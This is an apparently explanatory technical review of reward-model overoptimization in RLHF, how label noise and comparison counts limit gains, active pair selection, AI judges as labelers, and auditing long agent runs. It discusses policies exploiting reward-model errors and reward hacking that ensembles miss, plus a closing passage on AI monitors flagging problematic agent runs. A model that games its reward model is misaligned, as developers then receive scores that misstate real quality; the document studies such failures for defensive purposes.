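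Training the reward model on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced their decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score, so the limit was the number of labels rather than the number of training steps.

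The labels in this experiment had no noise, because the response that the gold model scored higher was always marked as preferred. A finite number of comparisons and an imperfect network were enough to cause the decline.

Random error in the scores doesn't fully explain it, either. If the true reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response rises with its score, at a fraction of the rate:

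$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, a response that scores three points above average has an expected true reward only 1.5 points above average. Selecting the top score also selects for error, so the policy looks better than it is, but this alone doesn't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues think that when the true reward does fall, the main cause is responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

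The effect of reward model errors also depends on their distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-$n$ when the true reward has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, the true reward keeps improving toward that limit as $n$ grows. With somewhat heavier (Laplace) tails, it levels off below the limit. With very heavy tails, it eventually falls back to the average of a random response, because an extremely high score is more likely to reflect a huge error than a good response. If errors are largest for bad responses, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-$n$ worse than choosing a response at random.

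Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such errors. At $n = 64$, the selected response has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores, but responses in that range have little effect on average accuracy. Gui and colleagues checked learned reward models on tasks with verifiable answers and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. Those tests had 32 responses per prompt, so they couldn't detect a decline that starts with more responses.

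### Reward models trained on different labels

Training two reward models on separate samples should reveal label noise that differs between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a test that split real human comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, trained policies against the first model, and scored those policies with both. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust.

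The gap between the two scores doesn't reflect errors that both models share, just as agreement between labelers can result from a shared bias. It also includes the effect of different prompts and responses in each half of the data, along with label noise.

A simpler reward model has fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of one sample. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one model from each pair to select responses. The paper's own method fits only 14 coefficients, on features that a language model extracts, and the paper attributes the method's robustness to this small number. This matches the idealized reward model, where the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

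In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added label noise to Gao and colleagues' design. They flipped 25% of the labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The five models' scores differed little at first when the labels were clean but much more when they were noisy, and in the noisy case the variance between them grew about 2.5-fold as PPO maximized their average score.

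In best-of-$n$ sampling with noisy labels, the true reward still declined when Coste and colleagues averaged the five reward models' scores, but not when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Averaging removes differences between seeds, but not errors from the wrong labels that all five models trained on. Disagreement probably works better as a warning that the labels provide little information about a response, because it can't reveal an error that every model makes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

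### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law relating the gold score to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that developers allow.

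The law comes from a model in which training amounts to picking from a list. There is a large set of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward of standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a valid answer with probability $p$. Labelers compare $M$ pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The policy then sees the labels and picks a valid response, while the starting policy picks without using the rewards at all. The expected gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy is at most

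$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ holds because a policy that stays close to one that ignores the reward can't concentrate enough on the best responses. The limit from $M$ holds because the labels carry information only about the responses that were compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are valid for a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than the best of these. The expected maximum of $m$ normal variables is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above their mean, which gives the logarithm and the square root.

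For the lower bound, Aouad and colleagues take $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full order. Picking the best valid one gives a gain of about

$$\Delta \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

when $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are both large. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$.

Noisy labels don't change the form of the law. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the construction ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons they win. Each response is in nearly $\sqrt{2M}$ comparisons, so random errors average out as $M$ grows. But noise increases the number of comparisons needed before the formula becomes accurate.

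The predicted gain grows very slowly with more labels. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the gain grows by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4. With $p = 1$ and no limit on divergence, the upper bound rises from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations of the true reward. Going from one million comparisons to two million adds about 2.5%. The gain grows faster when each prompt has few valid responses. With $p = 0.01$, the upper bound rises by a factor of 1.8 over the same thousandfold increase.

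The allowed divergence should grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A tighter limit wastes information in the labels, and a looser one lets the policy optimize beyond what the labels support.

If this law holds, random label noise may also harm the policy less than it harms the reward model. Flipping 30% of the labels in a set of 100,000 comparisons is like dividing the number of comparisons by 6.25, which would lower $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 8%.

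### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any $n$. They also tried reweighting the responses by their proxy scores, which imitates RLHF with a KL penalty.

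The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation each formula explained. The first three rows are for best-of-$n$, and the last is for reweighting. Each fit used ten training-set sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |
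| 4 billion (reweighting) | Clean | 0.970 | 0.963 |

In the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. They did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels.

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, which had an $R^2$ of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest proxy with clean labels. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because $\log M$ only doubles over the range tested and its square root is almost linear in $\log M$ over that range. The choice matters little for planning, since both formulas predict slow growth. The fits included a free constant, so they tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted ratio of 1.4.

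Proxies trained on more comparisons also saw more varied questions, since the number of prompts rose from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the number of steps also rose, from one to 500. Some of the rapid early improvement may come from these differences.

### What the law assumes

The main assumption is that developers fix the pairs in advance, without using any information about the rewards. In practice, they can compare responses from a policy that has already improved, or choose each pair based on earlier labels. With perfect labels and $p = 1$, a knockout tournament finds the best of $M + 1$ responses in $M$ comparisons. If developers instead plan in advance to compare every pair, the same number of comparisons covers only about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses.

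The theory also assumes that a label carries no information about responses outside the compared pair, but real reward models generalize. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 100 features, enough comparisons would determine all the weights, and the reward model could rank responses that nobody had compared. In that case only $K$ would limit the gain. Real preferences probably lie between these two cases, and the parameter $p$ crudely represents how much comparisons for one prompt help with another.

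The theory doesn't explain why the true reward falls in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In the theory, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the labels, so a policy's average score equals its average true reward, and more optimization can't make the true reward fall. A trained network's scores don't have this property, especially for responses unlike its training data.

Finally, these experiments leave out differences in taste, because a gold reward model applies one consistent standard and the only noise in its labels is what the researchers add. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design leaves out is the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues' design leaves it out too, and they name human preferences and actual policy training as the next tests.

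## How to spend a budget of human feedback

More rollouts reduce sampling noise in the policy's updates, and more comparisons reduce label noise, so developers need a separate budget for each. Comparisons are usually scarcer. Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, the 64,000 comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* would cost $6,400 to $45,000 and take five to seven months.

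### When more rollouts stop helping

In 2024, Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO, sampling 1 to 16 responses per prompt. They trained their reward models on both preference and correctness labels. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, mostly reasoning tests. The model averaged 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

| Size of reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
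|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Sampling four times as many responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Switching to the larger reward model, trained on the same data, added 1.2 points at four responses per prompt. But on a benchmark of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model did better, and scores fell with 16 responses. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the noise in the preference data.

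More prompts didn't help much either. The reward rose steadily as the policy trained on a pool of over 200,000 prompts, but most of the improvement on benchmarks came early. Larger policies also gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, 1.9 points at 200 billion parameters compared with 4.4 at 9 billion.

Cheng and colleagues used automatic checks and found that sampling up to about 512 responses per prompt could be worthwhile. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that errors in the reward model limited Hou and colleagues' policies more than sampling noise did.

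Developers can test for this by having people compare responses from an earlier and a later version of the policy. If the reward model's score has risen but people no longer prefer the later version, more rollouts won't help, and the money should go to new comparisons.

### One label or several per pair

If each labeler independently picks the better response with probability $p = 0.75$, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time ($0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25$), but the same three labels could have covered three different pairs.

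In the idealized reward model, when noise dominates, the value of a labeled pair is proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, the inverse of the factor by which flipped labels raise the noise scale. This quantity is 0.25 for a single label and 0.47 for a majority vote of three. Four pairs with one label each therefore have a total value of 1, and matching that with majority votes takes about 2.1 pairs, or 6.3 labels.

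Training on all three votes separately does slightly better and needs 6 labels, because a unanimous vote then counts for more than a split one. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) also gives theoretical support for keeping individual labels, and predicts that a model trained on majority votes becomes worse calibrated with more votes per example. Even a perfectly labeled pair has a value of only 1, so relabeling can never make one pair worth more than four new ones.

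*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached the same conclusion for ordinary classification when examples are cheap and workers are accurate enough. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used datasets of human emotion labels to simulate different ways of spending a labeling budget. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them on fewer. On one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 nats and the second by 0.22.

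Repetition makes more sense when the pairs themselves are expensive. If producing a pair costs $c$ times as much as labeling it once, and training uses every vote, the number of labels per pair that gives the most signal for the money is about

$$m^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}}$$

At 75% accuracy this is $\sqrt{3c}$. If producing a pair costs as much as labeling it once, two labels per pair are best, and if it costs ten times as much, five or six are. Short chat responses cost very little to generate, so one label is usually enough.

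Test sets are another exception, because a perfect reward model would score only 75% against single labels that are 75% accurate, compared with 84% against majority votes of three such labels. Developers also need second labels on a small random sample of training pairs to measure how often their labelers disagree. Labeling about 400 pairs twice would give the agreement rate with a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

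Developers can also make each label more accurate by choosing responses that differ more in quality. In the model analyzed in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), accuracy depends on the product of the labelers' sensitivity and the spread in response quality. Doubling either one raises accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%. Each label is then worth about 2.5 times as much by the $(2p-1)^2$ rule.

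### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The most valuable pair to label is one whose outcome the reward model can't predict but a person can. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) approximated this by choosing pairs with similar predicted rewards. It found that this worked better than other choices, and that collecting more of the labels in early rounds also helped, though the labels came from a synthetic judge. A small predicted gap is ambiguous, however, because either the reward model can't predict which response is better or the two are about equally good.

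*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by training many reward predictors at once. The Google DeepMind team started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced the labelers. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and sampled the "human" choice from that probability.

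They compared four algorithms, all of which collected comparisons in batches of 64 prompts:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every comparison from the starting policy, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** repeats this after every 400 batches, using responses from the latest policy and retraining on all the comparisons so far.
- **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy after every batch.
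- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF but also chooses which two responses to compare.

In the last algorithm, the reward model has 100 extra sets of small networks, each with different random initial weights. The policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and each set predicts which response will be chosen in every pair. The algorithm selects the pair where these predictions vary most across the sets to be labeled.

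If all 100 predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the pair is probably a near-tie. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the method's least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

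Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work achieved two- to fivefold gains.

Part of the improvement comes from updating the policy continuously. Earlier online methods could not sustain this because their performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Their method also uses many more sampled responses than labels. The online algorithm samples 2,048 responses for each batch of 64 labels, or 32 per label, and the exploration algorithm trains similarly.

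The paper's headline 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to the win rates and projected that one million choices with exploration would match one billion with offline RLHF. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the most data used in the experiment, so a small error in the curve's slope would greatly change the estimate.

The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated labeler whose tastes never change and whose errors are independent. The same simulator also judged the final policies. Real labelers differ in taste, and they may disagree on the same pairs that the 100 predictors disagree on. More labels can't resolve that kind of disagreement. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 also takes over 300 rounds, and training has to wait for people's answers in each round.

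### What the theory of exploration can guarantee

The square-root-of-log law for the value of comparisons assumes that developers choose every pair in advance, so it doesn't limit methods like this one. Theories of online exploration instead bound the *regret*, the total shortfall of the policies used during training compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, the average shortfall shrinks toward zero.

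Many of these algorithms are optimistic, meaning they favor responses that might turn out to be very good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this can go wrong when feedback consists of comparisons. Suppose the only possible responses are A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, each with a reward of 0. An optimistic algorithm may favor B and C because it is unsure how they compare with A. But if it samples both responses from its current policy, it will mostly compare B with C, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

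Li and Yan prove that one published algorithm can remain stuck in this way for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds with a probability of at least 16%. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. If $r_{\max}/\beta = 20$, that is over 240 million comparisons.

Their own algorithm compares a response from the newest policy with one from the previous policy, and it measures uncertainty relative to the policy it keeps updating. After $T$ comparisons, its regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the average shortfall falls as $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$. For small $\beta$, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons.

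The guarantee covers a fixed list of responses without prompts, and the bound grows at least with the square of the list's length, so it can't be used to predict how many labels a language model needs. It does support Asghari and colleagues' choice to measure uncertainty about the comparison their method will request, rather than about each response separately.

### Richer feedback

A comparison gives the model at most one bit of information about a whole response. Feedback on individual steps can provide more information and reduce the noise in the policy gradient. Suppose a response has 50 steps, all with gradients of similar size, and only one of them determines whether it succeeds. A reward for the whole response reinforces or discourages all 50 steps. A reward for only the decisive step would leave the average gradient unchanged and cut the gradient's variance about 50-fold, but someone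 has to identify that step.

Hou and colleagues replaced human ratings of steps with extra sampling. From each intermediate step of a mathematics solution, they sampled several continuations and used the share that reached the correct answer as the step's rating. A reward model trained on these ratings was better than one trained only on final answers at choosing the best of 64 solutions to MATH problems, at every model size tested. On science and coding questions, which had no step ratings in training, neither model was consistently better. Hou and colleagues didn't train a policy with the step ratings. The method also needs an automatic way to check answers, so it can't rate the steps of an essay.

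A written critique can also identify a mistake. Picking out one faulty step among 64 takes 6 bits, six times the most that a comparison can provide. But a critique has no gradient, so developers have to turn it into a training signal that does. One way is to have a model revise the response using the critique, then train on the revision or on a comparison between the two versions. This works only if the model understands the critique and doesn't introduce new errors.

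In distillation, a stronger teacher model supplies its probabilities for the next token at each position, often on responses that the student generated. This removes the noise from seeing only one possible next token. If two continuations are equally likely and the teacher assigns them equal probability, the student gets the exact gradient for that position the first time. Gradients still vary between contexts, so a batch still needs a variety of prompts.

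Distillation gives a 1,000-token response 1,000 targets from a single pass through the teacher, with no new human labels. But what the teacher learned about human preferences originally came from people, and the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. Distillation is a good way to reuse one set of labels for many smaller models. It can't by itself replace human feedback for a developer's most capable model, which has no better teacher.

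### Letting AI judges label the easy pairs

AI judges are language models that compare responses in place of people. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or 4 cents each. Liu and colleagues estimate that a human label costs 10 to 70 cents.

AI judges' errors are harder to average out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had AI judges vote several times on the same pairs from LLMBar, a deliberately difficult benchmark. One Qwen3 model's errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated votes. By the formula used earlier for correlated tokens, even an unlimited number of such votes is worth only about 1.05 independent ones. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7, which puts the limit at 1.4 independent votes. Combining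 different models also helped less than it would have with independent errors.

More AI labels won't necessarily help, because a judge that favors long answers will favor them on every pair. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial data barely helped, while adding curated pairs did improve results.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use AI labels for most pairs and reserve people for the likely mistakes:

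1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The reward model scores its own training pairs. When it strongly agrees with a label, the label is probably right. When it strongly disagrees, the procedure reverses the label automatically.
3. People label pairs from the uncertain region between these extremes, starting near the ones that the procedure reversed.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the most reliable AI labels. The cycle then starts again.

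Adding human labels for 6% of the dataset raised accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, adding human labels for 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy only about a sixteenth as much on HH-RLHF and a fifth as much on the summaries.

The weighting also mattered. In a separate test, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with the full method but only 75.8% when Xu and colleagues did not repeat the human labels or remove doubtful AI ones. At 40 cents for a human label and 4 cents for an AI label, labeling 100,000 pairs this way would cost $6,400 instead of $40,000.

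The savings might be smaller with ordinary labelers. If people agreed on these pairs about as often as InstructGPT's labelers did, even a perfect model would match only 73% to 84% of individual labels. Accuracies near 90% suggest that the reference labels were more consistent than that. The policies trained on mixed labels did better than those trained on all-human labels. On HH-RLHF, they won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while those trained on all-human labels won 55.7%, though another AI model judged those comparisons.

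### When cheap, correlated errors are good enough

In the idealized reward model, the choice between human and AI labels depends on the budget. With $d$ features, the model's squared error after $n$ human comparisons is about $4d/n$. An AI judge's labels follow slightly wrong weights. If the squared distance between those weights and the true ones is $b^2$, the error after $N$ AI labels is about $b^2 + 4d/N$.

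Suppose $d = 100$ and $b^2 = 0.01$, so the judge's weights are off by 20% when the true weights have length 0.5. Human labels cost 40 cents and AI labels 4 cents. The last column assumes an equal split of the budget and a judge whose bias affects only five known features, such as length and formatting, so the human labels only need to correct those.

| Budget | Error, human labels only | Error, AI labels only | Error, half of the budget on each |
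|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.080 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| $14,400 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| $50,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

AI labels are better for small budgets, because the random error from having few human labels is larger than the AI judge's bias. Human labels become better above $14,400, or above $3,600 if the judge's bias were twice as large. The combination is best at the two larger budgets, but only because it starts with the right list of biased features.

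Judge data alone can't confirm that list, because a judge's choices don't separate the quality of a response from the judge's taste in presentation. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out this limit and recommends testing the assumption with a few trusted labels, or by showing the judge the same content in different formats.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects the training loss without listing features. The method computes the loss with AI labels on all pairs, then subtracts the average difference between the AI-label loss and the human-label loss on the pairs that have both. In the paper's error bound, the contribution from $n$ human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI judge disagrees with people. With 10% disagreement, 1,000 human labels would reduce that term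 as much as 10,000 would without a judge.

In a test on movie reviews, researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the original labels for a random 20% of the whole dataset. Ordinary DPO won 83.9% of comparisons with the starting model, the corrected version won 93.3%, and DPO with all the correct labels won 96.1%. But random flips have no consistent direction, so this doesn't test the method against a real judge's biases. The "human" labels also came from GPT-4o-mini rather than from people.

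Choosing pairs actively can make a judge's bias worse. For example, a judge may favor long answers on some topics and short ones on others, with errors that cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over the selected ones. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose pairs that help separate human preferences from the judge's deviations. On data from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots, this reduced the estimated loss in policy quality by an average of 29.1% across 17 judges, relative to a similar method that ignored the judges' bias when choosing pairs. They also show that their method can do worse than the other if its model of the judge's bias is inaccurate.

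Evaluation has a stricter limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how many true labels are needed to estimate a model's average score without bias. If the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true ones, unlimited AI labels reduce that number by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so a tenfold reduction would require a correlation of about 0.95. The paper proves that the reduction is at most twofold if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

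This is consistent with the much larger savings in *RLTHF*, where the reward model could generalize from corrected labels and the judge's errors were concentrated in pairs that the method could find. But it is a warning for developers who rely on an older model to judge a newer, more capable one.

### Feedback on long agent tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone judges the result. A comparison that takes 2.5 minutes for two chat responses might take an hour for two long records of an agent's work, so 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000 hours instead of 42. If people judged the rollouts directly, total human time could grow faster than task length, because the noise scale can also grow, at most in proportion to length. Doubling the length could then double both the time per judgement and the number of judgements needed, which would quadruple the total.

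Comparisons of whole trajectories can also provide little information. If one attempt at a task goes very well and the other fails early, nearly everyone will pick the same one. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a regret bound for learning from trajectory comparisons that includes a factor for such lopsided pairs. If the largest possible reward gap between two trajectories doubles from 4 to 8, the factor rises from about 8 to 55. The paper's improved algorithm collects many trajectories first, then selects an informative batch of pairs to label, which several people can judge at the same time.

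Judging shorter segments, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did with video clips, would lower the cost of each label and show more precisely where an attempt went wrong. But a segment can look fine and still cause a failure much later, as when an agent deletes a file it will need. Asghari and colleagues suggest training a model to predict future reward from each point, so that segments get credit for their later consequences. They list applying this to agents as future work.

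The high cost of each judgement doesn't by itself justify several labels per pair. Extra labels are worth collecting when a pair is much more expensive to produce than to judge, as it might be if each attempt used a lot of computation but left a short result that a person could check quickly. If reading the record is the expensive part, one label per pair is still best.

When some tasks take longer to judge than others but their labels are otherwise equally informative, a standard rule from survey sampling is to collect labels for each task in inverse proportion to the square root of the time each label takes. A task that takes 100 times as long to judge should then get a tenth as many labels, which still means ten times as much human time. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a related square-root rule for comparisons between language models.

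An AI judge could read the record of every run and pass the suspicious ones to people, but people would also need to read some of the rest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs have a serious problem, and the judge flags 80 of those along with 300 harmless ones. People can check all 380 flagged runs. The other 9,620 still contain 20 serious problems, and a random sample of 500 would include about one of those 20.

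To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged runs has a serious problem, people would have to read about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no serious problems. At half an hour each, that is 1,500 hours. More AI votes can't replace this check if they tend to miss the same problems.
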